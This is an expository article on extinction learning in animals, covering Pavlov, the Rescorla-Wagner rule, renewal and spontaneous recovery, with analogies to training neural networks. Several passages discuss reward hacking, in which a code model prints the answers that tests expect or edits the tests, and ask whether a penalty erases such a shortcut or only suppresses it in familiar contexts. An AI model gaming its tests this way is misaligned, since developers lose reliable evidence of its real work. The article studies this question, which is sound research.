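# Extinction learning and the return of suppressed behavior, in animals and in trained networks

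## Conditioning, extinction and the question about trained networks

In the psychology of learning, extinction is the decline of a learned response when the outcome that maintained it no longer follows. A dog that has learned to salivate to a metronome because food followed the ticking will salivate less and less once the food stops. The word also refers to the procedure of withholding the outcome. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov described the effect in his lectures on conditioned reflexes, and psychologists have argued ever since about what happens to the original learning. The question matters in therapy because phobias and post-traumatic stress are treated with much the same procedure, in which patients are exposed to the thing they fear in safe surroundings. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) point out in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* that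 the fear often comes back in the following months.

People who train artificial neural networks face a similar problem. A network learns an unwanted behavior in training, further training penalizes it, and the behavior stops appearing. Nobody can tell from that alone whether it is gone. The animal experiments are relevant because they include many ways to test whether a vanished response can return. The two subjects are also linked more closely, because the best-known equation for conditioning is the simplest case of the mathematics used to train networks.

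### Learning a response and losing it

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a signal predicts an outcome. If food repeatedly follows a tone, for example, a dog begins to salivate at the tone. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus because it makes even an untrained dog salivate. The tone is the conditioned stimulus because it has this effect only after food has followed it. In operant conditioning, also called instrumental conditioning, the animal's own response produces the outcome. A rat that receives a food pellet when it presses a lever, for example, will press the lever more often.

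Edward Thorndike published the first theory of associative learning in animals in 1898, and it concerned operant learning. Later theorists mostly studied Pavlovian learning because, as Pearce and Bouton (2001) explain in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, an experimenter who sounds a tone controls every learning episode, whereas a rat at a lever determines when the reward comes. The best-developed theory is therefore about learning from signals, although a network trained on rewards for its own outputs is more like the rat at the lever.

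Both kinds of response extinguish when the experimenter sounds the tone without the food or lets the rat press without reward. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* describes a rat that has learned to run down a straight alley for food and runs less once the experimenter takes the food away. Extinction differs from forgetting. Myers and Davis (2002) note in *Behavioral and Neural Analysis of Extinction* that conditioned responses survive the passage of time alone quite well. To lose them, the animal has to meet the signal and find that nothing follows.

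Punishment reduces a response by adding an unpleasant consequence, whereas extinction removes the reward. If a rat receives a mild shock to the feet when it presses a lever, it presses less, even if pressing still earns food. Developers who want to discourage a habit in a network often keep the original reward and subtract from it when the habit appears, which looks more like punishment than extinction.

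Conditioning and extinction happen against a background that psychologists call the context. In a rat experiment, the context is mainly the chamber, with its shape, smell, lighting, background noise and floor, but it also includes the time and recent events. For a language model, a network that produces text, the closest counterpart is the form of the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues.

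### Erasure and inhibition

There are two broad explanations of why a response fades. Erasure means extinction undoes the original learning, so nothing is left to return. Inhibitory learning means the animal learns something new, which holds the response back and leaves the original learning at least partly in place.

Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, reached the second view by elimination. In a lecture demonstration, he sounded a metronome for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, without feeding the dog, until the sound produced only 3 drops of saliva. Twenty-three minutes later, with no training in between, it produced 6. A severed nervous connection was unlikely to repair itself that quickly, so Pavlov ruled out "irreparable destruction" of the reflex.

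Two findings counted against fatigue as the explanation for extinction. The salivary glands keep secreting through a long session as long as food follows the signal. Pavlov's colleague Dr. Perelzweig also trained a dog to salivate when a touch and a cold stimulus came together, as a signal for acid in the mouth. The cold alone drew no saliva. Yet after three applications of the cold alone, without acid, the touch no longer had any effect, and the touch and cold together had almost none. The reflex to touch had not been active during those applications, so it could not have tired. Pavlov concluded that the signal itself comes to set off a process that opposes the response.

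Pavlov also held that extinction can continue after the response has reached zero. Further unrewarded presentations of the signal deepen the extinction, so the reflex takes longer to recover. Two dogs that both give no saliva may therefore differ in what they have learned.

Later writers made the inhibitory view more precise. *Rethinking Extinction* (Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea that a signal can carry a positive and a negative association at the same time back at least to the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski. In *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning* (2002), the American psychologist Mark Bouton treats an extinguished signal as ambiguous, like a shout of "Fire!", which means one thing in a movie theater and another in a shooting gallery. In his account, the surroundings determine which of the signal's two meanings the animal acts on. This would explain why extinguished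 responses return when the surroundings change, when time passes or when the original outcome reappears without the signal.

Myers and Davis single out a rabbit experiment by Tait and Saladin (1986) as especially direct evidence that one signal can have two opposed associations at once. The rabbits received a shock near the eye and then a tone, the reverse of the usual order. Afterwards the tone made them lick less than control animals did, a sign that it had come to predict shock. When the experimenters switched to the usual order, the same rabbits were slow to learn to blink at the tone, a sign that it predicted the absence of shock. A single number for the strength of the association can't explain both results, because it would have to be above and below zero at once. The experiment did not involve extinction, though, so it shows that the two associations can coexist but not whether extinction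 creates the second.

The standard version of the erasure view is a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It treats learning as the correction of mistaken predictions. When an expected outcome doesn't arrive, the prediction was too high, so the association weakens. In *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), Samuel Gershman and colleagues call this account of extinction the model's main weakness and say that most researchers now think it is wrong.

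Erasure is still part of the debate. Dunsmoor and colleagues observe that the recovered response is usually weaker than the original and soon extinguishes again. Some of the original learning may be gone, or the inhibition may have grown stronger. Weak recovery fits either explanation, because no known measurement positively identifies an erased memory. Gregory Razran proposed in 1956 that extinction begins with partial erasure and continues with new learning that counteracts the rest, and Mark Barad, in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, also argues for both. Researchers still dispute how much of each occurs, and under what conditions.

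### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner's model fits on one line. On every trial, the associative strength of a signal changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where, following Pearce and Bouton,

- V is the associative strength of the signal, roughly how strongly it leads the animal to expect the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on this trial;
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how noticeable the signal is;
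- β is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcome, and together with α it sets the speed of learning;
- λ is the level at which learning stops for an outcome of a given size, and it is 0 when the outcome does not come;
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present on the trial.

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

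Earlier rules compared λ with the strength of each signal separately instead of with the sum, and they could not easily explain an experiment that Leon Kamin reported in 1969. Kamin taught rats that a signal A came before a shock, then added a second signal B and gave the same shock after the pair. The rats learned very little about B. The sum explains this result because A already predicts the shock, so the error is close to zero and B gains almost no strength.

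Suppose the only signal is a tone, with αβ = 0.3 and λ = 1 when food comes. The first pairing raises V from 0 to 0.3, and the second adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21. Each pairing closes 30 percent of the remaining gap between V and λ, so after n pairings V = 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is about 0.97 after ten. When the food stops, λ is 0 and the error is −V, so each presentation of the tone removes 30 percent of the remaining strength.

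| Trials so far | V while food follows the tone | V after the food stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With a single cue, the rule predicts almost no return of the suppressed behavior. V is the only thing the model stores about the tone, and 0.03 is close to its starting value. A rat that followed this rule exactly would still barely respond to the tone in another room or a month later. If food followed the tone again, the rat would relearn at practically the original pace, since the first new pairing would bring V to 0.32, against 0.30 for a rat with no history. Real animals relearn faster. *The Plasticity of Extinction* (Gass and Chandler, 2013) notes that animals that have stopped working for a drug need considerably less retraining than they needed training, and lists this among the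 evidence against unlearning. The single-cue rule also can't explain Pavlov's extinction beyond zero, because at V = 0 the error is zero and further presentations without food change nothing.

Theorists kept the rule despite this. It explains Kamin's result and many other findings, and neuroscientists later found that the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons tracks the kind of prediction error it describes.

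The fault may lie with using a single cue, not with the rule. Paskewitz and colleagues point out that Rescorla and Wagner's own paper included the context as a cue, and that pure unlearning appears only when modelers leave it out. If the model includes the room as a cue, the room takes on negative strength during extinction, because an animal that expects food and gets none learns about everything present. Eventually the room's negative strength cancels the tone's positive strength, so the prediction error is zero and learning stops. By then the response has almost disappeared, but the tone still has part of its strength. The same equation therefore predicts erasure or inhibition, depending on what else the learner can detect.

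### The same rule in a network

In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto credit two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, with first describing the equation, as a learning procedure for networks of simple artificial units. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) treats this Widrow-Hoff rule, the least-mean-squares algorithm and the delta rule as one method. It fits a linear prediction to data by correcting the weights as soon as each error occurs.

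The derivation is short. A linear unit has inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each equal to 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and it has a weight w for each input. Its output is the weighted sum y = Σwᵢxᵢ. Let t be the correct answer, and let E = ½(t − y)² measure the mistake. The slope of E with respect to any one weight is −(t − y)xᵢ. Gradient descent means moving each weight a small step down that slope, and with a step size η this gives

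Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ

With V as the weight, λ as the correct answer and αβ as the step size, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule for every cue that is present. An absent cue has xᵢ = 0, so its weight does not change.

A modern network may have billions of weights in many layers, and its output is no longer a simple sum, but training still moves each weight down the slope of a measure of error. This shared mathematics makes the comparison between extinction in an animal and correction in a network a technical question, but does not answer it. A single linear unit with one input can stop predicting food only by losing the weight behind that prediction. A large network can stop producing a habit in many ways. Gradient descent might reduce the error by shrinking the weights that produce the habit, or by building up others that cancel it in the circumstances where the correction took place.

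### What a penalty is, and what it might leave behind

A network starts with random weights. It receives an input and produces an output, and a program compares the output with a target. The program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight that way. A language model goes through this an enormous number of times as it learns to predict the next piece of a text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller or narrower set of data, such as a collection of good answers to users' questions.

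In reinforcement learning, the network tries out responses without being given a target answer. A grader gives each response a number, called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Developers can discourage a behavior by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever it occurs, but the training program still receives a single number. If the penalty equals the reward for a response, the total is zero, just as it would be if the reward had stopped. A rat at a lever can easily tell being punished from no longer being rewarded, but the two can give a network the same training signal.

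A proxy is something that usually accompanies what the developers want but is not the same thing. Suppose they train a language model to write programs and reward it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. Most programs that pass do work, but the model may also take a shortcut by looking up the answers the tests expect and writing a program that just prints them. If the shortcut earns reward, training strengthens it. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The developers notice, add a checker that recognizes such programs, and subtract points each time it finds one. The shortcut is now a penalized proxy, meaning that the network learned it because it accompanied reward and later training penalizes it. After enough of this training, the checker finds no more such programs.

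Erasure and inhibition both predict that the checker will find nothing. Their predictions differ for situations that the penalized training did not include, such as a programming language the checker never covered or a prompt laid out in an unfamiliar way. If the penalty erased the shortcut, the model should handle the new task as though it had never learned to print the expected answers, however the prompt is laid out. And if a grader mistakenly began rewarding the shortcut again, the model should need about as much training to relearn it as it needed to learn it the first time.

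If the penalty instead taught the model to inhibit the shortcut, that inhibition may depend on cues that were present while the checker was running. The shortcut should then reappear where those cues are missing, most readily on prompts that resemble those where it used to be rewarded. A little renewed reward should restore it quickly.

If the shortcut reappeared, that alone would not show that the earlier learning had survived the penalty. Printing the expected answers is easy, so a capable model might rediscover it in a new setting even if the penalty had completely erased that learning. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter needs to give the same new task to this model and to a second one that was never rewarded for the shortcut.

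## Extinguished responses that return when the context changes

Renewal is the return of a suppressed response when the context changes. To test for it, an experimenter trains an animal in one chamber, extinguishes the response in the same chamber or a different one, and then tests the animal somewhere other than where extinction took place. The experimenter gives no food or shock during the test, so the animal cannot relearn the response.

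The three letters in the name of a renewal design stand for the contexts of training, extinction and test, in that order. In ABA renewal, a rat learns in chamber A, goes through extinction in B and returns to A for the test. In ABC renewal, the test takes place in a third chamber. In AAB renewal, training and extinction share a chamber, and the rat moves to a new one only for the test. A developer who penalizes a shortcut on the same kind of prompt where it was once rewarded, and then releases the model for other uses, has roughly followed the AAB design. Results from animal studies are less consistent for AAB than for the other two designs.

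### Fear and food in two rooms

Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles reported one of the first demonstrations of this return in 1979. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Rats heard a tone before a shock in context A, then heard it without the shock in context B until their fear of it faded. When they heard the tone in A again, the fear came back, although no shock followed. Bouton and Bolles also found that the fear returned in a third context.

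In 1989, Bouton and Peck extended the question to conditioning with food. *SSCC TD* (Mondragón, Gray and colleagues, 2014) describes their design and uses it to test a computer model of conditioning. Two groups of rats received 40 pairings of a tone with food in context A. Group ABA then heard the tone 28 times without food in context B, while group AAA heard it 28 times without food in context A. A control group received 40 tones and 40 food deliveries separately, so the tone never signaled food. Finally, every rat heard the tone 24 times without food in context A. Because all the rats were tested in the same context, the context alone could not make group ABA respond more than group AAA. The control group showed how much rats respond to a tone that has never signaled food.

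Rats that were conditioned in room A and underwent extinction in room B responded to the tone again when they returned to A. *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context* (Bouton and Ricker, 1994) cites the experiment for this result and for an equally important second one. Rats that changed rooms after conditioning, without any extinction, responded to the tone about as strongly as before. The original learning therefore carried over between rooms much better than extinction did.

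ABA renewal has a weakness as evidence, though. The rat used to get food or shocks in room A, so it may respond more there because it expects them in that room, whatever signal it hears. The other two designs avoid this problem by testing the animal in a room where the signal was never followed by food or shock.

### All three designs with a lever

Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, tested every renewal design in rats that pressed a lever for food. Earlier studies had often found ABA renewal with food, heroin, cocaine and alcohol as the reward, but three studies that tested for AAB renewal of lever pressing had not found it.

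The contexts were sets of chambers in separate rooms. One set smelled of pine cleaner and had diagonal stripes on a wall and the ceiling, and another smelled of lemon extract and had floor bars at two heights. In the first experiment, 32 rats spent five half-hour sessions in A, where a lever press earned a pellet about every 30 seconds on average. Half the rats then had four half-hour sessions without pellets in B, and the rest had them in A. On the last day, each rat had ten minutes with the lever in each chamber, again without pellets.

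Rats in the ABA group pressed more than ten times as often in A as in B. The effect was much smaller in the AAB group, which pressed 67 percent more in B than in A, but all 32 rats pressed more outside the chamber where extinction had taken place. In a separate ABC experiment, 16 rats learned to press the lever in an anise-scented chamber and went through extinction in the lemon or the pine chamber. Fifteen of them pressed more in the chamber that was new to the task than in the extinction chamber.

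At the start of extinction, the rats that had just moved to B pressed less than the rats that had stayed in A. The move therefore reduced lever pressing even before extinction had taken effect. The same kind of reduction would make renewal smaller in any chamber except A, which explains part of the difference in the size of renewal.

Bouton and colleagues also tested whether the memory of food in A explained the large ABA effect. For every extinction session in B, one group spent four additional 32-minute periods in A with no lever and no food, which should have taught them not to expect food there. Their lever pressing still returned as strongly as that of rats without the additional exposure, and every rat in both groups pressed more in A than in B. Bouton and colleagues note that they tried only one schedule of reward, and that a richer one might have given the chamber itself more influence.

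All these tests took place without reward, which probably makes renewal look less serious than it is outside the laboratory. A smoker who lights a cigarette in a new place gets the nicotine, so the first renewed response also starts to retrain the habit.

### Why a new room is informative

ABC and AAB renewal are direct evidence that extinction depends more on its context than the original learning does. In both, the animal responds in a new room, which happens only if the original learning carries over better than extinction does. If both carried over perfectly, they would cancel as they did in the old room, and the animal would not respond. If neither carried over, nothing would prompt a response.

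Bouton and Ricker gave the first clear demonstrations of the AAB effect in Pavlovian conditioning, after two earlier experiments in the same laboratory had failed to detect it. In their first experiment, 16 rats pressed a lever for food in two contexts, A and B. In A only, the lights sometimes went out for a minute before a shock. The measure of fear was the number of presses in the dark minute divided by the total for that minute and the one before it, so 0.5 means no fear and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing. After 12 pairings the ratio was 0.15, and by the last of 32 trials without shock it was indistinguishable from 0.5. When the lights then went out in B for the first time, the rats showed more fear there than in A.

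A second experiment used food instead of shock and produced the same pattern. Rats pushed their heads into the food cup about ten times during the tone at the end of training and 0.4 times at the end of extinction. In the test that followed, they did so more often in B than in A. This ruled out the explanation that darkness in a new place had simply startled the rats in the first experiment and interrupted their pressing, because startled rats would visit the food cup less. In both experiments the effect was strongest at the start of the test and faded over further trials without shock or food.

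Extinction depends more on context than the original learning does, possibly because it comes second, after the animal has already learned one meaning for the signal. Alternatively, memory that nothing follows a signal may be especially dependent on context, whenever it is learned. Experiments that presented the signal alone before ever pairing it with an outcome favor the second explanation. Once the animal had experienced the signal both with and without the outcome, its memory for the absence of the outcome depended on context, regardless of which came first.

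### The Rescorla-Wagner rule with a room in it

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts a sizable recovery in another room only if the room is treated as a cue along with the tone. In one example, the tone and the room are equally noticeable, so they share every correction equally, and training continues until the error is zero.

- **Training in A.** The tone and room A both start at 0, and λ is 1. Learning stops when their sum reaches 1, which leaves each of them at 0.5.
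- **Extinction in B.** The tone brings its 0.5 and the new room brings 0, but λ is now 0, so the error is −0.5. Each cue takes half of the correction. The tone falls to 0.25 and B falls to −0.25.
- **Test.** The rat's expectation is the tone's strength plus the strength of the room it is in. That gives 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in A, 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in a new room C, and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in B.

So a simple error-correcting rule produces renewal without any special memory mechanism. It also gets the size about right, giving 0.75 for ABA renewal and 0.25 for ABC renewal against an original level of 1. Animals also respond less in renewal than they would without extinction, and their ABA renewal is usually larger than their ABC renewal.

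The rule makes the wrong prediction for the AAB design. Training again leaves the tone and room A at 0.5 each. In extinction they appear together, the error starts at −1, and both fall to 0, so the tone has no strength left in any room. Because the two cues always occur together, the rule always changes their strengths in the same direction. It can never leave the tone with a positive strength that a negative strength for the room cancels out. Making one cue more noticeable than the other does not help, since both still return to 0.

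One fix is to add a unit that represents the combination of tone and room. Mondragón and colleagues built their model around such units, and they count renewal among the effects that can't be explained without them. With three equally noticeable units, the same calculation gives 0.89 for the return to A and 0.22 for a new room, but still 0 for AAB.

Another repair to the rule counts the time between trials. During conditioning, Bouton and Ricker's rats waited an average of 22 minutes between the one-minute dark signals. If those intervals count as trials without shock, room A loses its strength and the signal ends up close to 1. Early extinction then lowers the signal to 0.5 and the room to −0.5, so moving the rats to room B at that point would produce a response of 0.5. As extinction continues, however, the intervals would bring the room's negative strength back toward 0, and the signal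 would have to fall further to compensate. This version of the rule therefore predicts AAB renewal, but long extinction should remove it.

### A room that selects a meaning

In Bouton's account, the room determines which of the tone's two meanings applies, rather than acting as a second signal for food or shock. Bouton and Ricker draw this as a circuit in which the tone has an excitatory link to the outcome. Extinction leaves that link intact but adds an inhibitory one. A control element, working like an AND gate, activates the inhibitory link only when the tone and the extinction context are both present. Outside the extinction context, the inhibitory link stays inactive and the excitatory link acts unopposed.

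The circuit predicts renewal in all three designs, which the two-cue rule cannot do, but it predicts too much renewal if the gate can only be open or shut. A rat would then respond at full strength in any room except the one used for extinction, and AAB renewal would be as large as ABA renewal. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues accept in their 2006 review, *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, that extinction is only partly specific to its context. Some of it may spread to similar rooms, and some may not depend on a room at all.

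Several experiments address whether the room acts as a signal itself or determines which meaning of another signal applies. If B acquires negative strength during extinction, as in the arithmetic above, it should also reduce responding to other signals. Bouton and his collaborators looked for this effect repeatedly during the 1980s and did not find it. They also obtained renewal without room A having positive strength. When they made a room strongly frightening, it increased fear of a signal only if that signal had been through extinction. A room that simply added its own strength to the total would have increased fear of any signal.

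Bouton and Ricker's third experiment addressed the same issue by giving the two rooms, A and B, the same history of shock and safety. One group of rats had a dark signal conditioned and extinguished in A, and a noise conditioned and extinguished in B on the same schedule. These rats still feared the dark signal more in B than in A, and about as much as a comparison group with no such history in B. Their learning in A was therefore specific to the dark signal.

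This evidence is good but mixed. Lovibond, Preston and Mackintosh used the same kind of balancing in 1984 with an ABA design, and renewal disappeared. Their result suggests that at least some ABA renewal comes from associations between the rooms themselves and shock.

### Inhibition of a particular response

When an animal has learned to press a lever, the room could also suppress that response directly. Robert Rescorla tested this in 1993. He trained rats to earn food with two responses, then extinguished one in the presence of a light and the other in the presence of a noise. Each response dropped most in the presence of the stimulus that had accompanied its own extinction. If the light had come to signal that no food was available, it should have reduced both responses equally.

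Writing about lever pressing in 2011, Bouton and colleagues left open two explanations of Rescorla's results. His rats might have learned to withhold a response when the light was on, or they might have learned that the response earned no reward when the light was on, and the two are hard to distinguish from behavior alone. If animals learn inhibition by responding without reward, those that respond most during extinction should show the most durable extinction. But in two studies of Pavlovian learning, the animals that responded more during extinction recovered more afterwards. Bouton's laboratory later favored the inhibition explanation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the extinction of a rewarded action as context-specific inhibition of the response.

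If the same holds for a penalized proxy, penalizing one version of a shortcut would suppress only that version, and only on prompts like those in the penalized training. A model that stops printing the expected answers might still edit the tests, because training never taught it not to.

### Where renewal is weak or missing

Khoo and colleagues compared the three designs in rats that learned to visit a fluid port when a sound signaled a drink. The drink was 15 percent alcohol for 36 rats and sugar water for 33. Training took 19 daily sessions and extinction took 12. A second sound that never came with a drink served as a control.

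Both sets of rats showed ABA renewal, but neither showed reliable ABC or AAB renewal. With data from the two drinks combined, the return to A added 7 to 18 visits to the port (95 percent confidence interval), while the move to a third context added 0 to 7, just short of statistical significance. The authors estimate that the ABC effect is three to four times smaller than the ABA effect, so it would be easy to miss in a group of 11 or 12 rats. Small groups do not explain the AAB result, because most rats visited the port less in the new context than in the old one, and this drop was significant among the alcohol-trained rats.

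Their survey of 16 earlier studies of reward learning shows how typical this is. All 15 studies that tested ABA renewal found it, as did all nine that tested ABC renewal, although one of those nine found it with sucrose but not alcohol. Only five of the 11 that tested AAB renewal found it, and one of those five had reduced the response by a method other than extinction. The table lists the counts beside the two theories, where 1 is the level of response before extinction. The columns for rats give the number that responded more outside the extinction context.

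| Design | Two-cue rule | All-or-none gate | Lever pressing (Bouton and colleagues) | Visits to a fluid port (Khoo and colleagues) | Earlier reward studies that found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0.75 | 1 | 48 of 48 rats | 19 of 23 rats | 15 of 15 |
| ABC | 0.25 | 1 | 15 of 16 rats | 15 of 23 rats | 9 of 9 |
| AAB | 0 | 1 | 43 of 48 rats | 6 of 23 rats | 5 of 11 |

Khoo and colleagues suspect that a difference in procedure explains the different results. Before training, the lever-pressing rats had collected food pellets in every chamber, including the one later used as the new context. The rats in the fluid-port experiments had visited the other contexts once each and had never found a drink there. A little food in B might be enough to make a rat respond there. Bouton and colleagues had considered the same possibility but thought it unlikely, because additional time in A without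 food had so little effect on ABA renewal.

Food in the new context can't fully explain AAB renewal, because it also occurs when the animal is working to avoid something unpleasant. Campese, Brannigan and LeDoux (2021), in *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, found all three forms of renewal in rodents that had learned an avoidance response. Responses suppressed by punishment also return when the context changes.

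A missing AAB effect is not evidence that extinction erased the original learning. The rats that failed to respond in a new context had received the same training as rats that responded strongly on returning to A, so there is no reason to think they had lost more of that learning. More likely, the original learning also failed to carry over to the new context. Similarly, a model that behaves well on an unfamiliar kind of prompt after a penalty may have lost the shortcut, or the shortcut may never have carried over to that kind of prompt. Testing the model on prompts that closely resemble those where the shortcut was first rewarded would help to distinguish between these explanations.

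Renewal varies a good deal from person to person. In learning tasks that involve no fear, only about half of participants show it, so a group average describes almost none of them. Researchers do not know why extinction depends on the context in some people but not in others.

### What counts as a context

An animal's internal state can also act as a context. Rats that lost a fear while on a tranquilizer became afraid again when the drug wore off, and rats that stopped seeking food while hungry started again when they were full.

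In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested two possible contexts against each other. Seven pigeons moved freely around a cross-shaped arena 3.5 meters wide, in which each arm had its own colored light and a large shape on a monitor. The birds pecked at one of two pictures on a small touchscreen near the floor, and the correct picture earned a pellet. For extinction, the experimenters changed both the arm of the arena and the background color of the touchscreen. For the test, they changed only one of them back.

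Restoring the original screen color produced an average of 14.2 renewed responses, compared with 7.0 for returning the bird to the original arm of the arena. Under the usual definition of context, the arm should have had the larger effect, because it surrounded the bird and was always present. In a second experiment, the color appeared only on the screen that started each trial and disappeared about a second later, when the pictures came up. The color then no longer produced any renewal.

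Peschken and colleagues conclude that animals learn what the context is by the same rules that govern other learning. On their account, a cue of any size becomes the context if it is present when the animal chooses and gets no reward. I would be more confident of this if the order of the experiments had varied. All seven pigeons did the second experiment last, and renewal declined each time the birds repeated the procedure, so practice may explain some of the drop. The first experiment's result does not depend on the second, however, and suggests that predicting which features of a situation will control extinction is hard. A neural network that learned from raw images has also shown renewal, though nothing in its design separated cues from contexts.

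### Making renewal weaker

Rats show less renewal if they are reminded of extinction just before the test by a brief visual cue that had appeared between extinction trials. Bouton's account predicts this, because the cue is a part of the extinction context that can be presented elsewhere. An experiment with college students tested the idea in the AAB design (its abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, where ABA stands for applied behavior analysis). The students learned which outcomes followed two cues, and then saw the cues without the outcomes. A stimulus from the extinction phase reduced renewal in the new context, but an unfamiliar stimulus did not, so the benefit did not come from distraction alone. The reminder did not work if it had accompanied only 75 percent of the extinction trials. Reminders are also of limited use because someone has to present them wherever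 the response might return.

In theory, extinction in several contexts should work better than extinction in one. In the two-cue example, the tone still had a strength of 0.25 after extinction in B. Extinction in a second new room would halve that to 0.125, and a third would leave about 0.06, so very little of the response could return in a room the animal had never seen. The response in A would fall only from 0.75 to 0.56, because room A keeps its own strength of 0.5 throughout. Results with animals have been less encouraging. Bouton and three co-workers reported in the title of a 2006 article that extinction in multiple contexts "does not necessarily make extinction less vulnerable to relapse".

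Whether very long extinction prevents renewal depends on the design. ABA renewal survives fairly extensive extinction, as the two-cue rule predicts, because learning stops once the tone and room B cancel out. AAB renewal is easier to remove. Tamai and Nakajima eliminated it in 2000 by extending the extinction of fear. In rats that had learned to avoid a saccharin drink because it came before illness, AAB renewal remained after three extinction trials but not after five. The rule predicts this once it takes the time between trials into account.

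With lever pressing, however, Bouton and colleagues found that rats given 12 sessions of extinction were no less likely to show renewed pressing in a new chamber than rats given 4. The rats given 12 sessions pressed less overall, but 14 of 16 still pressed more in the new chamber than in the extinction chamber, compared with 13 of 16 given 4 sessions. Pavlov may be right that extinction can deepen after the response has gone, but tripling the sessions here did not make it less dependent on context. Other methods change how the outcome disappears, for example by making it gradually rarer instead of stopping it at once.

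How strongly a response returns also depends on how it was trained, which a therapist or a developer usually can't change afterwards. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, the rats had only five or six sessions of training before extinction. A follow-up, *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal of instrumental behavior after extinction*, found that rats given more training showed stronger renewal, both in the original context and in new ones. Training in several contexts also strengthened renewal in a new context. By analogy, a shortcut that was rewarded for a long time and on many kinds of task should be harder to suppress everywhere than one that was rewarded briefly on a single kind, even if both have disappeared from the prompts on which developers penalized them.

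## Extinguished responses that return with time or with the original outcome

An extinguished response can also return when the animal stays in the same room. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after time passes without further training. In the classic case, the salivation of Pavlov's dog to the metronome doubled over a 23-minute break. In reinstatement, the response returns after the experimenter presents the original outcome without the signal. In rapid reacquisition, the experimenter pairs the signal with the outcome again, and the animal relearns the response faster than it first learned it.

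The Rescorla-Wagner rule with a single cue predicts none of these effects. Treating the room as a second cue helps explain reinstatement, because a shock in the room gives the room some positive associative strength. The return of the response with time is harder to explain, because nothing in the rule changes between trials.

### Recovery with time

Gregory Quirk measured how extinguished fear recovers over time. He conditioned rats, extinguished their fear and tested them, all in one context, and different groups waited between 0 and 14 days in their home cages before the test. Paskewitz and colleagues report that rats showed more fear the longer they had waited. Fear of a place also returns. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, rats lost their fear of a chamber in a 30-minute session, but the fear had returned when the experimenters tested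 them again one to four weeks later.

The evidence from people is less orderly. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, covered 242 studies and suggest that a delay of about 24 hours might produce the strongest recovery. This is hard to reconcile with the steady increase over two weeks that Quirk found. However, most of the studies used a 24-hour delay, and nearly all added their own manipulations, so the reviewers did not try to pool the results. They consider the mechanism of spontaneous recovery less clear than those of the other kinds of return.

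An experiment Robert Rescorla published in 2004 narrows down the possible mechanisms. Sixteen rats learned that a 30-second signal, a light for some and a noise for others, ended with a food pellet. They had 16 pairings a day for eight days, then eight days of the same training with the other signal. By then they were putting their heads into the food tray about 12 times a minute during either signal. The next day Rescorla presented each signal 16 times without food, and the rats' responses to the two signals declined together. Two days later both responses had partly returned, but the rats responded more to the signal they had learned second.

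The result held when the rats learned both signals together for most of the training, which largely removed the difference in order. Rescorla also found the same result in rats that pressed a lever and pulled a chain for food, and in pigeons that pecked at colored bars.

Many explanations of spontaneous recovery assume that what the animal learned in extinction fades, or loses its influence, as time passes. But the same amount of time had passed since extinction for both signals, so fading alone should have restored both responses equally. A rule that the psychologist Lynn Devenport proposed handles the difference better. It assumes that the animal remembers both experiences in full and weights each by 1 divided by the time since it happened. If extinction followed training by g days and the test comes d days after extinction, the share of the weight that belongs to training is

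(1/(d + g)) / (1/(d + g) + 1/d) = d/(2d + g)

Right after extinction d is close to zero, and so is the share. In Rescorla's experiment the test came two days after extinction. For the signal whose training had ended one day before extinction, the rule gives 2/5, or 0.40. For the signal whose training had ended nine days before, it gives 2/13, or about 0.15. (This counts all of the training as one experience on its last day, which is a simplification.)

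Rescorla thought the results favored accounts of this kind but judged that spontaneous recovery probably has several sources. Recovery also occurs when a signal first predicts one outcome and then a different outcome of equal value, which he found harder to explain as the result of comparing old and recent experiences.

### The original outcome on its own

In 1975, Rescorla and Heth found that shocks without the signal could reverse much of the effect of extinction. They suggested that extinction weakens the animal's representation of the shock as well as the association between signal and shock. A new shock restores the representation, and what remains of the association can then produce fear again.

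Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, tested this idea with 24 rats that pressed a lever for food. The erasure in their title refers to the reinstated fear, not to the original learning. The rats learned to fear a two-minute tone that ended in a shock, then lost the fear over four days of tones without shock. They then received four shocks without the tone. The next day, before hearing the tone again, some saw a light that they had also learned to fear, others saw a light that had never come with shock, and the rest saw no light. No shocks followed any of these signals.

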